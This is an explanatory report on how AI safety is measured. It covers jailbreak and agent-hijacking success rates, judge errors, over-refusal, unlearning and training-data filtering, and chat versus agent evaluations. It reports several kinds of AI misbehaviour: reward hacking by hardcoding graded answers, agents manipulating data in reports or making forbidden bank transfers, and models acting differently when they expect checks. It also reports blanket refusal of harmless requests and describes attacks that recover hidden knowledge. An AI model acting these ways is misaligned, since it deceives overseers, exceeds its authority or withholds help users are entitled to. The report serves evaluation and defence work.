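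An attack success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per model. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that the institute evaluated 22 models with 1.8 million attempts and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is about 3.4 per 100 attempts, but every model was vulnerable, so the rate per model is 100%.

A tester with several attacks also has to decide whether to report the success rate of the best single attack or the share of requests on which at least one attack works. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the requests, the first figure is 10% and the second is 100%. Researchers have used the same name, "Top-1", for both.

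### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They treat a rate as an estimate of some underlying quantity, just as the share of patients in a drug trial who survive three years is an estimate of the share of future patients who would. They find that studies of AI attacks often make the equivalent of comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another, a mistake that a larger trial wouldn't fix.

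To define the underlying quantity, testers have to specify what counts as a violation, which population of harmful requests they care about, what the attacker knows and can do, and how to aggregate results across tries. For one try, the quantity is the probability that a request drawn from that population gets a violating response. For k tries, it is the probability that at least one of k responses violates.

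Two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate, which Chouldechova and colleagues call *conceptual coherence*, and if each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Statistical significance isn't enough, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of whatever the tester is measuring. A precise definition isn't enough either. A tester could define a violation as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the rate would have nothing to do with safety.

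One of their examples is a 2023 study of *jailbreaks*, attacks meant to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreak with an established one. On a version of Meta's Llama 2, the new method had a success rate of 0.89 and the old one 0.31. But the new method had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the old one had only one. A request with just a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the extra tries.

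Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests on two sizes of Llama 2. They collected 49 responses to each request under each of 49 settings that control how random the model's responses are. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the responses became more random.

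A constant average can hide such a change because the rate for repeated tries depends on how the successes are spread over the requests. Suppose one system always answers 20 of the 100 requests and never the other 80, while another answers every request 20% of the time. Both have a one-try rate of 20%. After 49 tries, the rate is still 20% for the first system but over 99.9% for the second. More randomness moved Llama 2 towards the second pattern. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but more went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and many of those succeeded within 49 tries.

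A sophisticated attack can therefore look less impressive when compared with simple repetition. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreaks on eight models with 160 harmful requests. When they sent the requests to Llama 2 once, without a jailbreak, the success rate was 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times, also without a jailbreak but with the model's output set to be very random, and got 0.83. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 0.88, with about 50 tries per request, and most of the others scored below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't clean either, because they used a different judge. They expect the two judges to agree on most responses but didn't test this. Still, the result is a good reason to require a new jailbreak to beat plain repetition before calling it effective.

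The choice of requests can also make an attack success rate invalid. Some of the 160 requests were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in the "political activities" category with OpenAI's policy at the time. One was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had concluded that OpenAI's models often broke the company's ban on political uses, but many of the answers they counted as violations may have been permitted.

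Results from the same test may not be comparable over time. If a developer trains its next model on the test requests, the attack success rate may fall because the model has learned to refuse those particular requests. This would be gaming even if the developer didn't intend it.

### How judges can reverse a ranking

A judge's errors distort an attack success rate just as a filter's errors distort a count of flags. The same formula applies, with the true success rate in place of prevalence.

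Using the same judge for two models doesn't make their rates comparable, because one model's responses may be harder to classify. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but it measures 46% for one model and 60% for the other. The table shows the sensitivities and specificities that these figures imply, and what the same judge would measure if model A were the less safe of the two.

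| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's specificity | 84% | 70% |
| Measured rate if both true rates are 50% | 46% | 60% |
| True rate if A is less safe | 55% | 45% |
| Measured rate in that case | 49% | 57% |

In the last case, model A gives in to attacks more often, but the test ranks it as safer.

When violations are rare, much smaller errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models have true violation rates of 1% and 3%, and the judge catches every violation. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of the safer model's harmless responses as violations, but only 1% of the other model's, the measured rates will be about 6% for the safer model and 4% for the less safe one.

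Andriushchenko and colleagues scored their jailbreak with two judges, which ranked Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in opposite order. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Haiku and 40% on Sonnet, while a judge built on a GPT model gave 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. Unless the judges used different definitions of success, at least one ranking was wrong. The researchers also noticed that both judges often misclassified one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as a violation, an error that was rare with other models.

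Judges can also favour particular attacks. Some jailbreaks confuse a model into producing nonsense or an irrelevant answer, which a judge may count as a success. For one jailbreak, a judge that looked for set phrases gave a success rate of zero on every model, while another judge gave rates of up to 43%. Response length may matter as well. HarmBench, a widely used set of attack tests, found that success rates fell when models wrote longer responses. Adding text to the end of a harmful answer shouldn't normally make it harmless, so Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's error rate changes with length.

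False alarms inflate the measured attack success rate much more when testers make repeated tries. Suppose a model refuses every request and the judge wrongly marks 1% of its refusals as violations. The measured rate is 1% for a single try, but the rate for at least one success in 50 tries is about 39% if the judge's errors are independent. A tester who reports the rate for many tries therefore needs a judge with a far lower false alarm rate than one who reports a single try, or a person to check every apparent success.

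Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers report a judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method, and statistically correct the attack success rates where the judge's errors differ. This requires people to label a sample of responses from every model in the comparison. A single accuracy figure for the judge isn't enough, because it was 80% for both models in the example above.

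### The model that refuses everything

The easiest way to get a perfect attack success rate of zero is to refuse every request. In the Substack essay *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, tairc points out that such a model would also refuse people asking about public records, safety education or harmless technical matters. A broken model would score just as well, because error messages, like some of those in the Reuters test of Grok, count as successful defences.

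The remedy is to report the attack success rate alongside the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. A model that achieves a 0% attack success rate by refusing everything would then also show a 100% wrong refusal rate.

The second number can also show the downside of an apparent improvement. Suppose a round of safety training cuts the attack success rate from 10% to 5% but raises wrong refusals from 2% to 12%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the test rates hold in ordinary use, then for every million requests the model gives 50 fewer harmful answers and refuses about 99,900 more harmless ones. That tradeoff may be reasonable if the harmful requests concern biological weapons, but probably not if they concern rude jokes. Readers can't see the tradeoff if a company publishes only the attack success rate.

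The harmless requests have to resemble the harmful ones. If they are all about cooking and holidays, a model that refuses anything containing the word "poison" will pass both tests, even though it won't help a parent who asks how to treat poisoning after their child has swallowed bleach. But a test set made up of harmless requests that resemble attacks will exaggerate how often the model refuses harmless requests in ordinary use, where most requests are nothing like an attack. Such a set is better for comparing models than for estimating how many users are affected.

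Poorly chosen attack requests make the two measures conflict. If the attack set includes the dating-app question, a model lowers its attack success rate by refusing to answer it, which makes the model less useful but no safer.

A yes-or-no verdict also misses partial help. tairc recommends that evaluations check whether a model refused for the right reason and still gave whatever help was safe. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison but gives the number of a poison-control centre has done better than one that only refuses, but both get the same score on an attack test.

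### Attempted and completed violations

Testers can count what an AI agent tries to do or what it succeeds in doing. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tried to measure both in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They gave two open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, control of transfers in a simulated bank. The rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. The instructions were ordinary requests to move money, with no attempt to trick the models.

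In one version of the bank, the software blocked forbidden transfers, and the researchers counted each blocked transfer as an attempt. In another, the software allowed the transfers, and the researchers counted completed violations. On tasks that required some arithmetic before the transfer, Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the environment suppressed nearly half of the model's unsafe intentions. The design doesn't support this, because the 41% comes from the version in which the software blocked nothing. The two figures come from different runs, so they don't compare attempts with completions in the same set of runs.

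The gap may even come from dividing by the wrong number of runs. The paper reports running 50 scenarios per category in each version, but 41% of 50 is 20.5, which can't be a number of runs. It gives a sample size of 100 for this comparison, which is the total for both versions. If Llama 3.1 broke the rules in 41 of 50 runs in each version, the attempt rate would be 82%, and dividing the 41 completed violations by all 100 runs would give 41%. The model would then have broken the rules equally often in both versions. This is a guess, because the paper gives only percentages, but it fits all the figures for this category.

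The finding that Llama 3.1 often tried to break the rules doesn't depend on the gap. But it comes from a single simulated task and a model released in 2024, so the rate is weak evidence of how often newer agents would try.

The distinction is useful even though this study measured it poorly, because counting only completed harm doesn't show how much a system's safety depends on its guard. Suppose two agents each carry out 1,000 tasks behind a guard that stops 99% of forbidden actions. One attempts a violation in 800 tasks and the other in 10. On average, the first completes eight violations and the second 0.1, so both look fairly safe. If the agents then get a new tool that the guard doesn't cover, the first may complete 800 violations.

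It also wastes data. In a test of 50 tasks, the first agent would have about a two-in-three chance of completing no violations, and the tester might conclude that it was safe. The same test would record about 40 attempted violations. Even this count could be too low if the agent recognises the test and behaves better than usual.

Completed harm is still the right measure for some purposes. A bank's customers lose money only when a transfer goes through, so they should care about completed violations, provided that the guard and the agent's tools stay the same. Completed harm is also the better measure for comparing two guards around the same agent, since a guard isn't supposed to change what the agent tries to do.

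A count of blocked actions is weaker evidence than either. An agent that repeats the same forbidden transfer 20 times adds 20 to the count, while an agent that gives up after the first block adds only one. Like a count of flags, it also falls when the guard misses more violations. Yu and colleagues avoided the second problem by using a simulated bank in which the guard recognised every forbidden transfer, which they note is unrealistic.

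### What official guidance asks for

Defences that scored well on a fixed set of attacks have often failed against attackers who adapted to them. For example, when CAISI tested an agent built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest known hijacking attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had held back during development. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

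CAISI therefore asks evaluators to update their attacks for each new system, consider repeated attempts, and report results for each task as well as the average. Its 57% average success rate covered tasks as different as sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing a user's files for ransom. Attacks that tried to steal files had a low success rate, but one success would do much more damage than many unwanted emails.

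The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidelines published through NIST, recommends that developers compare the expertise, time and resources of their *red team*, the group hired to break the safeguards, with those of a realistic attacker. If the red team has less of any of these, the developer should compensate by making the team's task easier, for example by giving it more access to the model. The red team should also know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and should have no incentive to fail.

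Red teams can't build a weapon to find out whether a model would help with it, so they attempt a safer proxy task. The draft also has a sensible rule that this task should be at least as easy as the real one, so that failure at it is some evidence that a real attacker would fail too. A harder task could make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

Developers should have evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it, and should consider testing the model with and without its safeguards. A low attack success rate on the protected model doesn't by itself show that the safeguards caused it, since the model may be unable to do what the attackers want even without them. The institute admits that there are few techniques for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real-world conditions.

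In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute asks a developer to state first what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, then describe the safeguards and document how well they work. The developer should also plan regular retests, because new jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that worked at launch. Finally, it has to decide whether all of this is sufficient and explain why in writing. Stating the requirement first makes it harder to choose a flattering definition of success after seeing the results. The institute also wants outsiders to gather some of the evidence or check what the developer has gathered.

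Neither the British outline nor the American draft sets a standard number of tries or a maximum success rate. More recent official documents on testing methods don't set them either. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft that covers only automated benchmarks, though CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, issued a best-practice document that explicitly excludes red-team testing of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses. Two companies can therefore both follow the official advice and still publish attack success rates that aren't comparable.

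## Removing dangerous knowledge from models

Refusals and filters leave dangerous knowledge inside a model, so an attack that gets past them can extract it. Developers can instead try to produce a model that lacks the knowledge. *Unlearning* trains a finished model to lose knowledge of a subject, such as dangerous pathogens. *Pretraining data filtering* removes documents on the subject before the model learns from them. The usual evidence that either method worked is a lower score on a multiple-choice test. For filtering, developers also count the documents removed. The test score can be low and the document count high while the model still has much of the dangerous knowledge.

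### What a low score can mean

Many researchers use WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions written by experts. Its biology questions cover facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons, so the test is a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random answers should score about 25%.

Suppose a model scores 70% on a test of dangerous knowledge before unlearning and 30% afterwards. The training may have erased the facts from the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, or it may only have stopped the model from expressing them in answer to such questions. The score is the same either way, but in the second case someone may be able to recover the facts by retraining the model or finding the right prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes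 an argument that safety training often adds a "wrapper" that suppresses capabilities without removing them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal precisely. They take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights would be the same, apart from chance, had the true year been the other one. Write Y for the true answer, θ for the weights before unlearning and U for the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if and only if

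I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly, by trying to recover the facts.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

If a model's score recovers after it is retrained on the removed facts, that doesn't prove the knowledge was still hidden in the model, because the retraining may have taught it those facts again.

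Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They apply unlearning to all the facts, then retrain the model on 628 questions about some of them and test it on 157 questions about the others. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help the model work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. So if retraining on the first set restores facts in the second, the model must still have had them in its weights. The method works because unlearning suppresses both sets of facts in much the same way, so undoing the suppression for one tends to undo it for the other.

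Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. One method reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text. Another, called RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes such text, and the third trains the model on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. On held-out facts from the model's original training, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy, which shows that most of the information had been hidden rather than removed.

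The 88% is the unlearned model's accuracy divided by the original model's after both have had the same retraining, not the share of lost accuracy that returned. If the original scored 80%, the unlearned model would score about 70%. But random guessing would score 25%, which would count as a "recovery rate" of 31%. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the rate in this example is about 83%, which still supports the conclusion.

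Deeb and Roger also checked the test on cases where they knew the right answer. They invented people with random birthdays, then took a model that had never been trained on these birthdays and retrained it on some of them. It scored at most 31% on the rest, so the retraining taught it little or nothing about them. They then built a model that they knew contained hidden information. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

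Deeb and Roger found an exception when they taught a model the invented birthdays and then applied ordinary unlearning. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. Tests that use recently taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from the original training. A small flaw in the list of facts can also reverse this finding. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. The result changed after a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to fix the duplicates.

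Independent facts are hard to collect. Deeb and Roger started with 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity and kept 785 after removing overlaps, and they see no easy way to divide a skill such as programming into unrelated parts. A low recovery rate also doesn't prove that the facts were removed, because unlearning could have hidden each one in a different part of the model, in which case exposing some might not expose the others.

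### Unlearning results in 2026

New methods still do well on standard tests but poorly after retraining. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that scored 0.970 on one version of a test built on fictitious facts, against 0.828 for the next best method. The paper reports that both methods "suffer" when the models are retrained. But the retraining used the same facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, so, unlike Deeb and Roger's design, it can't distinguish hidden knowledge from relearned knowledge.

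A model that recovers little may also be broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of a Llama model. Two versions whose changes were mostly confined to the target subject regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Some others regained little because unlearning had already ruined their general behaviour. Accuracy on unrelated material therefore has to accompany the result:

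| State of the model | Target score after unlearning | Other abilities | Held-out facts after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge removed | Near guessing | Intact | Near guessing |
| Knowledge hidden | Near guessing | Intact | Near the original score |
| Model broken | Near guessing | Damaged | Often low |

Even unlearning that damages a model's other abilities may not remove the knowledge it targets. In one experiment, Deeb and Roger made unlearning so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, but retraining still restored much of the knowledge that had seemed lost.

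Other evaluations use prompts instead of retraining. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) imitates a user who already knows part of the removed subject by adding background material to the prompt that is progressively closer to that subject. *REBEL* (2026) finds that neither standard forgetting scores nor the speed of relearning reliably ranks methods by how much knowledge an attacker can recover with adaptive prompts. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), current benchmarks can show that unlearning has failed but can't certify that it has succeeded, because each one tests only certain ways of recovering the knowledge.

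### Filtering documents before training

Filtering the training data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge if it catches the relevant documents, because the model never learns the facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats.

Their strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This removed 8.42% of the documents (roughly 35 million) in the main stage of training, and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that had more scientific text. A milder version used the same filter in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a classifier and removed only 4.96%.

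| | No filter | Strict filter | Milder final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-stage documents removed | 0% | 9.36% | 4.96% |
| Biothreat questions, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat questions, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The milder filter removed about half as many final-stage documents but had nearly the same effect. The number of documents removed is a poor guide to a filter's effect because most of the flagged documents may be irrelevant, as with Amazon's scan of its training data. In one evaluation, the list of terms caught 98% of relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A third version removed flagged documents only if the classifier gave them a score of at least 0.5, which amounted to 0.94% of the main-stage documents. Based on the classifier's scores, only about one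 in nine of the documents that the strict filter removed was more likely than not to be relevant.

The two biothreat tests also give different results for the strict filter. When the model sees all the options together, filtering eliminates about 42% of its advantage over guessing. When the model rates each answer without seeing the others, filtering eliminates all of it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models use shortcuts when they can compare the options. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology test, and three other models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw the options but not the question. The researchers therefore dropped the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three had guessed correctly, and the table shows results without them.

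The filter might also have lowered scores by removing too many documents containing test questions, leaving models unfamiliar with exams. To check, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on other multiple-choice questions. Both gained about two points, so the gap remained.

### How long filtering lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained their models on text about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

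This test measures something different from Deeb and Roger's. The retraining text covers the same subject as the test questions, so even a model that knew none of the answers can learn some of them from it. The result measures how hard it is to teach the model, not whether it still had the knowledge before retraining.

A second experiment is better evidence of whether a model has hidden knowledge. The researchers retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which should teach them very little about biological threats. The filtered models' scores didn't change. But *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working, so the knowledge that returned must have been in the model already.

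### Where filtering does not help

A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A model connected to a search tool could find such passages by itself, so a test without documents would overstate how well filtering works for that model. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model. This argument is convincing for a single fact but less so if the model can combine and explain many documents.

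Circuit breaking did better on this test because it impaired the model's use of the information even when the answer was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering gave better protection across attacks, though no defence withstood attacks that combined retraining with supplied documents.

Filtering is also less reliable against behaviours than against knowledge. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be abusive requires no special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

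The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers warn that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist.

### Filtering results in 2026

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

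Measuring how well a model predicts medical text favors the filter, because one version of the filter works by turning off training on that task. Rathi and Radford therefore also used multiple-choice exams and open questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and an AI judge rated their answers to the open questions about ten times less correct.

Their comparison with unlearning is less favourable to document filtering than *Deep Ignorance* is. Restoring the largest model's performance took only 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as much after the strongest form of token filtering. The two studies used different subjects, filters, model sizes and post-training safeguards, so no single figure describes how much longer filtering lasts than unlearning.

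*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn patterns in protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected most others. But retraining on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, and larger models also needed more retraining relative to their original training. Rathi and Radford found the opposite relative trend in their models, so it is unclear whether the effects of filtering will last longer in much larger models.

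The protein study also confirms that the number of entries removed is a weak proxy. At one model size, removing 42 times as many entries made the performance loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as large. In the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for about 78% of the average loss, so the average loss could be large even if the removal gave almost no protection against a particular virus.

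How much knowledge a filtered model appears to recover depends on the model it is compared with. When Maiwald and colleagues retrained the filtered model only on tasks involving non-viral proteins, its score on viral-protein tasks rose by 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same retraining also improved the unfiltered model, and compared with that improved model, the gap shrank by only about a fifth. Deeb and Roger avoid this mistake by giving both models the same retraining before calculating the recovery rate.

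Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and they stress that their scores measure the models' ability with viral proteins, not their ability to cause harm. No benchmark yet estimates such models' ability to cause harm from their ability with viral proteins.

Expert assessments are nonetheless fairly positive about filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that work on pretraining data can build strong safeguards, but that the experiments are expensive and error-prone. Outsiders have had little information with which to check filtering at AI companies. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered their data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

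### When raising the cost is enough

Deeb and Roger concede that removal is a stricter standard than safety may require. If a company keeps its model's weights private, users can't retrain it freely, and hiding the knowledge from anyone who can only type prompts may be sufficient. But it is hard to show that the knowledge is hidden well enough. They cite a model treated with RMU that resisted many automated attacks but not handwritten ones, so a low attack success rate would have been misleading. Testing for removal avoids this problem, since no prompt can extract facts that the model doesn't have.

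If anyone can download a model's weights, the relevant measure of protection is the cost of restoring the removed knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a retraining run like the longest in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing, which is a weak barrier. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable training text to be the larger obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Cost estimates should therefore include data and expertise as well as computing. For protein models, data adds little to the cost because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

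## Safety training judged by chat tests and by agent tasks

Unlearning and data filtering try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Ordinary safety training leaves that knowledge in place and rewards the model for behaving acceptably, often in example conversations. Developers then ask the model chat questions and count the bad answers. But many models now also work as *agents*, which run programs, edit files and send messages over many steps. A model can answer every chat question well and still break rules as an agent, so a chat score can overstate what the training achieved.

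### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reward hacking* is earning the score without doing the task. Suppose a model has to write a sorting program, and the grader tests the program on ten lists. The model could write a program that recognises those ten lists and prints stored answers. This program would get full marks but couldn't sort any other list.

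*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that training on outcomes encourages reward-seeking, because paying attention to the grader earns a high score under almost any scoring rule. It cites earlier work in which models trained on coding tasks wrote in their reasoning that they intended to hack the reward.

Reward hacking learned in coding exercises may spread to other behavior, which would make it a greater safety concern. *ClawSafety* (2026), a paper on agent safety, cites a study by Betley and colleagues in which training models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, made them misbehave in unrelated ways. Writing insecure code is not the same as cheating a grader, so the study is only indirect evidence that reward hacking could spread.

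In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how misalignment spreads from reward hacking. This section does not report the study's method or figures, and takes its evidence on chat and agent tests from other work.

### How a chat score can declare success

Suppose a model misbehaves on 40% of chat questions and 40% of agent tasks. Its developer then gives it safety training that uses only conversations. The training works well on conversations and hardly changes the model's behavior elsewhere.

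| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat questions with a bad response | 40% | 2% |
| Agent tasks with a violation | 40% | 38% |
| Average, with equal numbers of each | 40% | 20% |
| Average, with nine chat questions per agent task | 40% | 5.6% |

A developer who tests only with chat questions would report a 95% reduction in misbehaviour. Adding a few agent tasks wouldn't help much if the developer published a single average, which would still be an 86% reduction (last row). The developer would have to report the chat and agent rates separately.

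Chat tests also tend to measure whether the model refused a harmful request, which leaves out much of what can go wrong with an agent. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, says a safe action has to meet three conditions: it accomplishes what the user wants, it stays within the authority the user granted, and it is not under an attacker's control. A score based on refusing or complying omits the second condition. For example, an agent asked to free disk space might delete the only backup, which exceeds its authority even though the request was harmless.

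The same paper claims that no training on inputs and outputs can make an agent's actions safe if the input doesn't show what the user intended and authorised. This is a good argument for stating permissions explicitly in training and tests, but it is less convincing as a general objection to safety training, since developers can often supply the missing information.

### What happens when models get tools

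The most direct comparison gives the same model the same kind of task with and without tools. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues found that replacing text-only output with working tools raised violation rates from zero to as high as 85%. This is apparently the simulated-bank study, so the figure has the same limits as that study's other results. The zero is also hard to interpret without knowing what would have counted as a violation in text-only output, because a model that can only write text can't transfer money.

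*ClawSafety* proposes more generally that safety in chat does not fully carry over to agents. One study it cites suggests that models trained on detailed safety reasoning may refuse too much in chat but still obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they work with as agents. Another, by Plaut, found that safety training survives later training for helpfulness, although the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differs between chat and agent settings. *ClawSafety* takes this as direct support for its hypothesis, which seems too strong because a different trade-off doesn't show that the safety training failed in either setting.

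Agent tests can also cover too few situations. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) includes two tasks in which a model checks whether experimental data meet statistical thresholds and writes a report. Models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, frequently by manipulating the data, and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. A developer who had only the grant task would conclude that the models were nearly always honest with data. We can't tell from two scenarios which difference in wording caused the gap, but its size is a strong reason to test many versions of a task.

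Task length matters too, for the same reason as the number of tries in an attack test. If an agent has an independent 0.1% chance of doing something unauthorised at each step, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a 1,000-step task.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that employees used for long tasks. It failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. The company then built new tests from the incidents, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. OpenAI now says that tests should match real use in the kinds and length of tasks. It also reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in production. But OpenAI also changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls, so the safer behaviour can't be attributed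 to better tests alone.

Tests of this broader kind can affect a release. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model did worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. A test that only counted refusals of harmful requests would have missed the failure to ask for permission.

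### Narrow tests and deliberate concealment

A model that behaves well in chat and badly as an agent may have learned good behaviour only in the situations its training covered, and nobody tested it in the others. A model that was deliberately concealing misbehaviour would instead behave well because it expected to be checked, and misbehave when it didn't. Both could produce the same gap between chat and agent scores.

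To distinguish them, testers can keep the task fixed and change only whether the model believes its work will be checked. Suppose the model in the example above breaks rules in 38% of agent tasks. If the rate stays near 38% whether or not the model expects a check, the training probably covered too little. If the rate is 5% when it expects a check and 38% when it doesn't, the model is adjusting its behaviour to the observer.

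| Evidence | If training and tests covered too little | If the model conceals misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent task, with and without an expected check | Similar violation rates | More violations without a check |
| Chat questions, with and without an expected check | Good behaviour in both | Worse behaviour without a check |
| New agent tasks after safety training on other agent tasks | Fewer violations, whether or not the model expects a check | Fewer violations mainly where the model expects a check |
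| The model's written reasoning | Little about graders or detection | Sometimes plans to avoid detection |

No single row is conclusive. A model told that nobody is checking may not believe it, so equal rates are only weak evidence against concealment. Its written reasoning may also leave out what matters. A model can be both poorly trained for agent tasks and sensitive to observers.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* applies a similar idea to training by measuring how sensitive four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model are to their beliefs about the grader. The snapshots come from different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. If this kind of training causes models to seek reward, the later snapshots should be more sensitive than the earlier ones. Greater sensitivity would rule out the explanation that the model simply behaves differently in chat than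 with tools. It would not by itself prove concealment, because a model might try to please a grader without trying to deceive anyone.

The two data-checking tasks show why the experiment has to keep everything else the same. The models may have been more honest in the grant application because its wording resembled their safety training or because it suggested closer scrutiny, and the 66.7% and 4.5% rates fit both explanations. Wider training and testing should fix the problem if the wording was the cause, but if it was the suggested scrutiny, the fix also requires tests that the model can't recognise as tests.

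### Keeping graders away from the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read it and flag plans to cheat. Penalising a model for flagged reasoning can reduce the flags while the misbehaviour continues. The reasoning is therefore better evidence if it doesn't affect the training score.

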